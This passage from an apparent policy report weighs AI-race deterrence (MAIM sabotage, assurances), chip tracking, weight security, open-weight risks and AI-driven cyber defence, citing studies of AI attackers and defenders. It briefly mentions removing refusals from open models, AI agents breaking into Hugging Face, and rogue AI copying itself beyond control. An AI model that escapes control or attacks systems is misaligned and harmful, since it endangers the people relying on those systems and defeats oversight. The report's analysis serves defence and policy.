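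Delaney estimates rough probabilities for the case where the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% for the whole sequence.

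The same numbers imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This need not mean nuclear war, since the Americans might rebuild and carry on. But two in five effective attacks would fail to produce a settlement. These are one analyst's guesses, and MAIM would be much less attractive if American leaders were more stubborn than the analyst assumes.

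### Differences from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD because it relies on attacking first. Nuclear peace depended on each side keeping weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so neither had anything to gain from attacking first.

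Wildeford and Delaney raised related doubts about whether a state would reliably retaliate and whether anyone could tell who had carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because the comparison with MAD was only meant to help explain MAIM. They say MAIM works through prevention, since sabotage makes a project fail whether or not the victim finds out who did it. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

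They are right about that, but this is hard to reconcile with their answer on red lines. If early sabotage is meant to warn a rival that it has gone too far, the rival has to know that it was sabotaged and by whom. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the rival gets no warning, and its engineers may simply start the run again.

The comparison with Iran is also limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to American air strikes in 2025, while China and the United States both have them. Timing is also harder under MAIM than under MAD. A president in a nuclear crisis can wait, because a submarine that can retaliate today will still be able to next month. A state that plans to sabotage an AI project may lose its chance by waiting, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block the attack. Each side therefore has a reason to act early,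 when it has the least information.

### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the AI war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other secretly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample, and players in a game have less to lose than real governments.

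If sabotage can only delay a project, states would have to rely on punishment, which means attacking things other than AI. In the model, adding a modest penalty can be enough to deter a project. A 72% chance that rivals will stop the project doesn't deter it, because the average gain from pursuing it is still 8. If rivals also inflict a loss of 10 whenever they detect the project, the average gain falls to −1. But real punishments are at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

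Rehman and colleagues add that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The last row of the table shows this situation, where most of the money is already spent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when a rival refuses to stop. The rival has to divert money from research to protection, and it may choose less alarming methods if other states threaten to sabotage only the riskiest ones. If it fortifies its sites and refuses inspections, it reveals its intentions to other states.

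In the model, protection can backfire by making the project more expensive. Suppose it doubles the cost to 40, so that rivals need to stop the project only 60% of the time to deter the state. If they still detect 90% of projects and can stop 70% of those, they succeed 63% of the time, and the state is better off giving up. If the new defences cut the 70% to 60%, rivals succeed only 54% of the time, and the state goes ahead. So the reply holds only against defences that are expensive and not very effective. When a state fortifies successfully, Hendrycks and Khoja say that others could justifiably consider "sober next steps", which presumably means moving up the escalation ladder.

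A further problem is that a laboratory that leaves itself open to sabotage by Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals, because the same security protects against both. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM have a reason to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see in and interfere by cyberattack instead of by missile. Yet when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what would do most for the security of AI, protecting the weights of the best models ranked high. Their top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell such protection, but few people would object to protecting laboratories from theft.

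### Why threats need assurances

The threat "stop, or we will sabotage you" gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. The rival making the threat must therefore credibly promise not to use the pause to get ahead and then crush the state that stopped. The leading state also needs to reassure its rivals, who will be less tempted to attack its AI projects if they think they would survive its victory. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust.

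They define "trampling" as using overwhelming AI power to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI would make this possible, but a government might start a war just because it fears being trampled. They propose that the United States show that it wouldn't trample anyone even if it could.

American assurances may not have to convince China completely. In an invented example, China rates the harm from a preventive war at 30 and the harm from being trampled at 100. Leaving aside the chance that the war fails, China should attack only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 30%. It believes there is an 80% chance that the power to trample it is possible, a 70% chance that the Americans would get that power first, and an 80% chance that they would then use it. Multiplying these gives about a 45% chance of being trampled, so China attacks. If American assurances lower the last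 figure to 50%, the chance falls to 28%, and China waits.

Getting even this far is difficult, because an aggressive government has every reason to imitate a peaceful one. Patell and Guest show this with a set of simple games. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling China. If it gives up 50 today to make a gesture of goodwill, it can't recover that loss, so the gesture doesn't change what it will do once it has the power. It will still make the gesture to protect itself from attack in the meantime, so Beijing learns nothing from seeing it. A promise is worth more if breaking it brings a penalty. But the penalty has to be at least 100 to stop the aggressive government, and a bad reputation may not do that much harm to a country that no longer needs anyone's help.

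AI makes the problem worse in two ways. A penalty that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. And a president who sincerely promises restraint may himself feel differently once he has gained such power, whatever his successors do.

Patell and Guest suggest starting with modest steps, such as appointing officials with a record of caution and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Developers could also include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how their models should behave. Each of these steps would be weak alone, and a future government could reverse most of them.

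Patell and Guest also suggest more speculative measures that go much further. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. The United States could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. But China would have to be sure that there were no secret chips or unrestricted weapons elsewhere, and each side would look for ways to fool the sensors that these systems rely on. The United States might also take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

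Even a perfectly kept American promise not to use AI to dominate other countries would not protect China from an AI that the Americans had lost control of. To address that risk, China would need evidence that the American project is safe, or a way to stop it. The section on stopping AI that has spread covers whether anyone could deter the escaped system itself.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A country can also prepare to survive a rival's AI progress without trying to prevent it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Frelinger and Mueller, who was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM, want to make America's AI industry harder to knock out and develop counters to an enemy's new AI-enabled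 weapons, rather than win the AI race or slow it. A country confident of surviving has less reason to attack first, and its rival has less to gain from attacking it.

Mazarr proposes a similar alternative, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI and strengthens its society against a long series of separate dangers, including terrorism and loss of control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

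These plans conflict with MAIM over whether to protect AI infrastructure from attack. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and fortify it so that nobody can destroy it in a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want it visible and exposed, and would see fortification as a warning sign. Hiding and scattering chips would also make a ban harder to verify, so these preparations may make it harder to end the race by agreement.

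For bystanders, resilience has an advantage over MAIM because much of it helps whatever causes the disruption. Mazarr's list of resilience measures includes better protection for critical infrastructure, disaster recovery, and practice at working when systems are down. A hospital that can run safely on paper for a week is better prepared for a criminal attack, a faulty patch or a Chinese strike on an American data centre.

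The weakness of relying on defences and promising not to interfere with a rival's AI is that this assumes there will be time to adapt. A country can copy its rival's advances and repair the damage if the rival's AI improves over many years. But if the rival makes a decade's progress in a year, the defences may be obsolete before they are finished, and the country would have given up its only chance to stop the rival by promising not to interfere.

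## Keeping dangerous AI from malicious groups and individuals

MAIM's threats are aimed at governments and their data centres. A small group may have little more than a rented room and a cloud account, and the police may not know it exists until it attacks. Some groups also care little about punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. They fear that a similar group guided by a capable AI could make something far worse, such as an engineered virus that spreads by itself.

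Prosecution can still deter an extortionist, who has to contact the victim, collect payment and turn it into something he can spend. Each step gives the police a chance to catch him, which they don't get with someone who expects to die in the attack.

When the threat of punishment won't deter malicious groups or individuals, governments have to deny them the means to build or use dangerous AI, often by deterring their potential suppliers. Chip dealers, cloud companies and engineers with access to a model's weights can be found and have something to lose, so the threat of prison or a fine can stop them from supplying a fanatic whom the same threat would not deter.

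### Tracking chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control these chips as they control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. The chips' built-in software could also shut them down if they left the permitted country or their permission to run expired.

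*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. The true number could be quite different, since researchers extrapolate from known schemes. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

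One way to find diverted chips is to measure how long they take to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply by fibre from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A late or missing reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved, but it is a reason to send an inspector.

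*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar. But they think the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. They expect it to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end smuggling.

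By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that a House committee's version gave the department up to a year to act. That version also accepted "periodic" audits without saying that they must be random, so an owner who knows when the inspector is coming can put the chips back in time.

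Even perfect chip tracking would constrain China more than it would a criminal gang. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which few gangs could afford even without controls. But running a trained model takes very few chips, and a gang can rent them by the hour. Chip controls affect gangs mostly indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models the gangs might later steal or download.

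### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it, and can then remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. Hackers might steal the weights, but employees might also sell them, hand them over under pressure from a foreign government, or publish them because they believe AI should be free.

Some remedies are ordinary office security, such as vetting people and giving access only to those who need it. Others are still in development, including hardware that protects a model's weights while it is running and a tamper-resistant module to hold them. Both are among the top ten priorities in the survey by Gekker and colleagues.

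Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing model weights. They think stopping the best state hackers could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think theft by a rival superpower is less dangerous than publishing the weights, because a superpower is much less likely than a terrorist group to release a virus. That seems right, but a state that steals weights may guard them so badly that terrorists can steal them too.

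Small risks also add up, because malicious groups need only one leak to get a dangerous model. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of losing its weights to someone who publishes them. The chance of at least one leak is about 23% in the first year and 54% over three years. Improving security at one company is of limited use if the other four don't improve theirs.

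### Safeguards on hosted models

Most people use the strongest models through a company's servers, so the company can refuse requests. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and add filters that scan prompts and answers. Some also build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Checking customers' identities lets a company give a virologist access to information it would refuse an anonymous user. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that developers be presumed to share liability when someone uses their model to cause serious harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving these measures.

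Checking users' identities helps AI companies stop attackers from trying repeatedly. If a dangerous request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past all the filters, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the attacker's account after ten attempts and the attacker can't open another, that chance falls to about 1%. An attacker with a supply of stolen identities could keep opening accounts, which would bring the chance back up to near 63%.

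Safeguards work less well when a harmful request looks like a legitimate one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. Security testers need the same help, so a company that refused these tasks for everyone would also be blocking defenders.

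### What open-weight models change

All three barriers fail for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. A group that downloads one doesn't need to steal a model or acquire the chips to train one. It can run the model on its own machines, where nobody can cut off its access, and use known methods to remove the refusals. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or fix their safeguards.

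The barriers can still delay access to the newest abilities as long as open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

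How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a closed model released seven months before it. No one was defending the simulated networks, so these results don't show how the models would do against an alert security team. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber abilities, so the gap is not clearly closing.

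Denying malicious actors access to dangerous AI therefore delays them by months, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it. If a company gives defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, they can fix many of them before attackers can use an open model to exploit them. A browser that updates itself can benefit within weeks. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that software in power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years, sometimes decades. A four-month delay only postpones an attack on these systems unless their operators use the time to disconnect old machines or prepare to work without them.

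### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Delay is not enough if an ability is so destructive that no one can safely have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning that it destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, physics is different and anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

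Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police can't reliably stop people before they act, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. There are always some people who would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom argues that if almost anyone could cause mass destruction, only extremely effective preventive policing would keep the world safe. This policing would need to cover every country, so the world would also need much stronger global governance.

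An example with invented numbers shows why the policing would have to be so good. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon in a given year, there would be 800 such people in a population of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still face about a 55% chance of at least one attack a year. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to stop all but about one in 80,000.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers and officials monitor the feeds for signs of forbidden activity. He thinks it might be wise to develop the ability to introduce such policing quickly, though he doesn't recommend building the system now or claim that his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true.

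The most obvious objection is that this would end private life. It would also put many innocent people under suspicion. If the computers flagged all 800 would-be attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else, they would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every attacker. Officials would need far more evidence than a flag before arresting anyone, and gathering that evidence would intrude further on people's privacy.

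The people running the system might also misuse it. A government that can detect every conspiracy to release a virus can also detect plans for protests and strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and under a single world authority there might be no free country left to flee to. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could lead to despotism but argues that a society facing a true black ball might have no better option. But a government could build the system to guard against a black ball that never comes, and its citizens might be unable to get rid of it.

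AI alone also seems unlikely to create the situation Bostrom describes. Instructions for making a virus don't provide the DNA, equipment or practical skill. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders, which is much less intrusive than watching everyone. As long as at least one necessary step remains difficult and possible to guard, governments have alternatives to universal surveillance. The argument for more intrusive measures would become much stronger if AI and cheap automated laboratories removed those steps.

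### The case for open models

Fear of concentrated power is also a reason to publish model weights. If all the best models are closed, a few companies and the governments that regulate them decide who can use advanced AI and for what. Anyone can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI warns about the risks, but it also says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

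Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

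Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should restrict it only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, most open releases could continue, but an international agreement would forbid publishing the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Wrongly releasing a model is a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding one, because a company can publish a model later if it turns out to be safe but can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

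It would be hard to get every developer to follow a rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, whose developer is in Beijing, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. If the rule applied only to American companies, a terrorist could download a Chinese model instead.

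## Defending against malicious AI with other AI systems

People who favour defensive AI expect that someone who wants to misuse dangerous AI will eventually get it, whatever governments do to control chips and model weights. They want likely victims, such as hospitals and software companies, to be using AI to protect themselves by then. These organisations can download any capable Chinese model that a terrorist can.

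Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, has argued that if an ill-intentioned group can build a harmful AI, larger and better-funded groups can build AI systems that specialise in stopping it, like a police force. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the broader idea of defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack instead of speeding up everything equally. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that export controls and voluntary safeguards can't keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy. Nouri would keep both but add a "digital immune system" of AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to deviations.

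The best argument for this view is that defence can still work after a ban or nonproliferation has failed. Once a company patches a flaw in its software and its customers install the patch, criminals, foreign governments and rogue AI can no longer exploit that flaw. Defence also doesn't require a treaty with China or surveillance in people's homes. As AI improves, both attackers and defenders get better models.

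Many executives and researchers in the AI industry favor using AI systems to defend against malicious AI, according to *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026). Some of their companies sell defensive AI, so they would profit if they were right.

### What defensive AI can do

Defensive AI systems differ in how much they do without human approval. The most limited kind checks a program's code for flaws before release and proposes repairs, which a programmer can accept or reject. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, teams built systems that do this work autonomously. Nouri cites the competition as proof that AI can find and patch flaws automatically. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies a model for the same purpose, and TheBlaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) repeats a report that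 the model found thousands of serious flaws during its early preview.

Such a system needs access to the code, and someone has to test that each repair works and breaks nothing else. It also needs to be right most of the time. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a tool with too many false alarms wastes engineers' time and makes them distrust the findings that matter. AWS has published 14,822 code samples to test whether models can tell real flaws from code that only looks risky. A missed flaw leaves customers no worse off than before, but a bad repair can reach every customer at once, which is how the hospital in the opening example lost its records.

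Intrusion detection runs continuously while software is in use. Banks already use it to spot fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use it to catch phishing. Nouri also suggests training models on a power grid's normal readings so that they can detect an intruder before equipment is damaged, and using models at DNA-synthesis companies to check orders for fragments of dangerous viruses.

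Attacks are hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose a hospital's network records a million events a day, and 20 of them belong to a break-in. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 170 hours of work a day. If a second AI system reads the alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones but only 10% of the real ones, about 36 remain, which take six hours to check. The hospital now misses four of the 20 events, but it can discover the break-in from any one of the others.

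AI developers can also look for attackers among their own customers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to ban 832 accounts for violating its rules on hacking. But developers can't ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines, so potential victims need their own detectors. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, predicts that AI agents will open a gap in detection because they make attacks faster, cheaper and less dependent on human operators.

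A detector that only raises alerts does little direct harm to outsiders, though it collects sensitive data that someone could steal. The harm usually comes from responses to its alerts, such as when a bank declines a genuine payment or a laboratory waits a week for a legitimate DNA order.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake file, password or server that no honest user has a reason to touch. If someone touches it, the defender gets an alert that is much less likely to be false than one from an ordinary detector.

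The best-known figures on how AI attackers treat decoys come from Horizon3.ai, a company that sells AI-based security testing. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) showed 21 AI models 174 examples of what an attacker might find while exploring a system, including harmless items, real weaknesses and decoys, and had the models choose what to attack. Over 10,962 decisions, the models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people in an earlier study of 47 participants. The models' reasoning often mentioned a possible trap, but they still attacked the decoy in 73% of those cases.

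Decoys may reveal an AI attacker without protecting anything else on the network. In a study that used a questionnaire rather than live break-ins, decoys made human participants target real weaknesses 22% less often. They had no such effect on AI models, which targeted both the decoys and the real weaknesses. The models were also better than the humans at identifying real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct against 44%. The study doesn't support the claim by Horizon3's chief executive, reported in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, that well-placed decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete".

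Attackers can also adapt. In an independent test by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, AI attackers identified 19% of decoys when they hadn't been briefed about decoys and 97% when they had. The Horizon3 study found that attackers don't always avoid decoys they recognise. But if briefed attackers learn to avoid them, decoys become much less useful. An attacker that passes three decoys, with an independent 78.5% chance of touching each, has a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If the chance per decoy is 5%, this falls to 14%.

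For now, decoys catch some AI attackers outside the laboratory. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reported that Amazon's decoys recorded agents running on ARTEX, the hacking tool the FBI warned about, between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The consultancy Booz Allen says its strongest arrangement of decoys, which it connected to automatic responses, cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own two-hour tests. This figure also comes from a seller, but decoys plausibly do more good when they trigger an immediate response. An employee who opened a decoy by mistake would trigger the same response.

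### Automatic containment

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used tools like ARTEX against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA did not say how many, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. It said attackers use the tools to exploit the same flaws with the same tactics as before, but can work faster and reach more organisations. MeriTalk also cites the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

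Human procedures are often too slow to stop malicious AI. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, says that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to switch off an important system still takes an hour. An organisation can close that gap by letting an AI system act first and having people review what it did. The system might lock an account, block a connection or isolate a machine. In September 2026 Nvidia announced a free platform for monitoring a company's AI agents and potentially quarantining those that misbehave.

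To act safely, a defensive AI system needs clear limits on what it may switch off, a quick way to undo its mistakes, and some measure of its confidence. How confident it should be before acting depends on whose losses count. Suppose a bank's AI suspects an attack on a payment server, and shutting the server down would certainly stop the attack.

| Losses counted | Cost of a shutdown | Cost of a successful attack | Shut down if the chance of an attack is above |
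|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's only | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Also outsiders' losses from the shutdown | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Also outsiders' losses from the attack | 40 | 200 | 20% |

A bank that counts only its own losses would shut the server down on slight suspicion, and most of the harm would fall on people who need to pay wages or buy medicine. A successful attack would hurt those people too, so shutting down is sometimes right even when everyone's losses are counted. But the bank has little reason to set the limit higher than 5% unless a regulator or a contract makes it pay for part of the disruption.

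Mistakes may also spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Jackson applies to AI, argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, with little slack for noticing errors. Automatic containment deliberately removes some of that slack. If one bank's AI wrongly disconnects from a payment network, another bank's AI might treat the loss of contact as a sign of attack and disconnect too.

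CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI agents' autonomy and keeping them from having broad access to critical systems. In *Tjänstefel att inte använda AI för att säkra företaget*, Serge Lachapelle, a technology investor who used to work at Google, similarly advises small companies to let an agent read but not write, and to have a person fix what it finds. That is sensible for a nightly check of known flaws, but it leaves the company with the hour's delay during an attack. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent take small, reversible steps at once, such as locking one account, but require a person's approval before it disconnects a hospital ward or a payment system.

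### A guardian AI

The most ambitious proposal is a guardian AI with standing authority to stop other AI systems on computers its operator doesn't own. LeCun's comparison with the police suggests something close to this.

A defensive AI system would need legal powers that few organisations have if it were to act on a machine without the owner's permission. A security company can act on a customer's machines with permission. Without it, perhaps only the police could act, and only against something illegal in their own country. Armies and intelligence services have wider powers abroad, but using them may amount to an attack on another state. Governments are already widening these powers for human-run operations. In August 2026, Trump announced that federal law enforcement could work with private firms on offensive cyber strikes against foreign attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's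 *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*.

A guardian AI's mistakes would directly harm outsiders, because attackers often work through other people's computers. This autumn, a gang broke into a cloud backup provider to reach its customers. A guardian that shut the provider down might have stopped the gang, but the customers would have lost their backups. If a guardian shuts down a computer in another country, that country's government might see the shutdown as a foreign attack.

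A guardian powerful enough to stop any other AI would also be the most dangerous system to lose control of or have stolen. Whoever ran it could use it against rivals and critics. Proponents therefore have to show that people can reliably control a very capable AI, which supporters of a ban say nobody can yet do. A later section discusses whether a guardian could catch a rogue AI that has already copied itself.

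### The advantages of each side

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend or achieve to offset a given effort by an attacker. The usual argument that it favours attackers is that an attacker needs only one gap. If an organisation has 200 systems on the internet and each is secure with an independent probability of 99%, the chance that all of them are secure is only 13%, and an AI attacker can try all 200 at little cost. Roth points out that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so small or unusual organisations could hope that nobody would look at them closely. AI agents make it affordable to examine those organisations closely too.

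Roth proposes having fewer systems to attack. If the organisation switches off 150 systems it doesn't need, the chance that the remaining 50 are all secure rises to about 61%. This requires no AI, and a hospital that does it properly puts no one else at risk.

After a break-in, a single mistake can expose the attacker, who usually still has to find passwords, move between machines and reach the valuable data unnoticed. If there are five steps and the defender has an independent 30% chance of spotting each, the defender will spot at least one 83% of the time. Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore security company, tested ten leading AI models, and all ten broke into its test system, a task the company called trivial. But at least half were inconsistent at stealing passwords and moving between systems, according to The Straits Times. Better models will probably reduce this weakness, so defenders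 can't rely on it for long.

Defenders can also inspect their own systems before anyone attacks. They have the code, the passwords and a map of the network, all of which an outside attacker has to discover. This advantage is greatest in new software, where a company can use AI to remove flaws before any customer installs it.

A patch protects software already in use only once people install it, and publishing the patch alerts attackers to the flaw. According to TheBlaze, Google reports that attackers now use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws behind published patches. On 21 October 2026, security companies disclosed serious flaws they had found with the help of AI in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Hacking attempts then surged into the millions, though The Straits Times says it is unclear whether the attackers used AI.

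Faster repairs may not help much. Suppose a software supplier takes ten days to write a patch, attackers need two days after its release to exploit the flaw, and a hospital needs 30 days after its release to install it. The hospital is exposed for 28 days, even if AI cuts the supplier's work from ten days to one. The exposure falls only if the hospital installs patches faster, which leaves less time to check that they won't break anything.

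Attackers can also tolerate more failure than defenders. An attacker whose AI breaks something or tries the wrong password just tries again, but the owner of a defensive AI that makes as many mistakes may switch it off.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Several groups have tried to measure the balance between attack and defense by making AI systems attack and defend the same computers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending AI agent. Both teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine and break into the other team's, and lost points if its machine's services stopped working. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed. The percentages below are out of 46 because each match had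 two teams.

| What the agent had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack: break into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: repair at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: repair a flaw and keep services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defence: do both and let no intruder in | 15.2% |

The defenders seem to be well ahead only when the test doesn't require them to keep the machine working. They often interrupted services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. A person who depends on those services would care much more about the third row than the second.

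The remaining differences under these stricter conditions were not statistically significant, so Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers and defenders were close to parity. But with only 46 attempts, they could easily have missed a real difference. The results in the first and third rows are compatible with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Human operators also had to redirect some of the agents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that 40–50% of similar contests between different models ended in ties, and presents this as a sign of comparable abilities. But a tie can also mean that neither side achieved much. In the matches run by Balassone and colleagues, the most common result was a draw in which neither side captured anything.

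*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) used larger networks and a stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked each network first without defenders and then with AI defenders. On an undefended network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 "flags", hidden files that stand for stolen data. A single defender on one machine made almost no difference, and in one placement the attacker captured 21. With a defender on every machine, or one defender in charge of all of them, the attacker captured none. The one defender in charge of all the machines cost $1.31 in computing, compared with $63 for 30 separate defenders.

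In a simulated military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when there was one. In a company network, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, but this range is for the best arrangement of defenders in each network.

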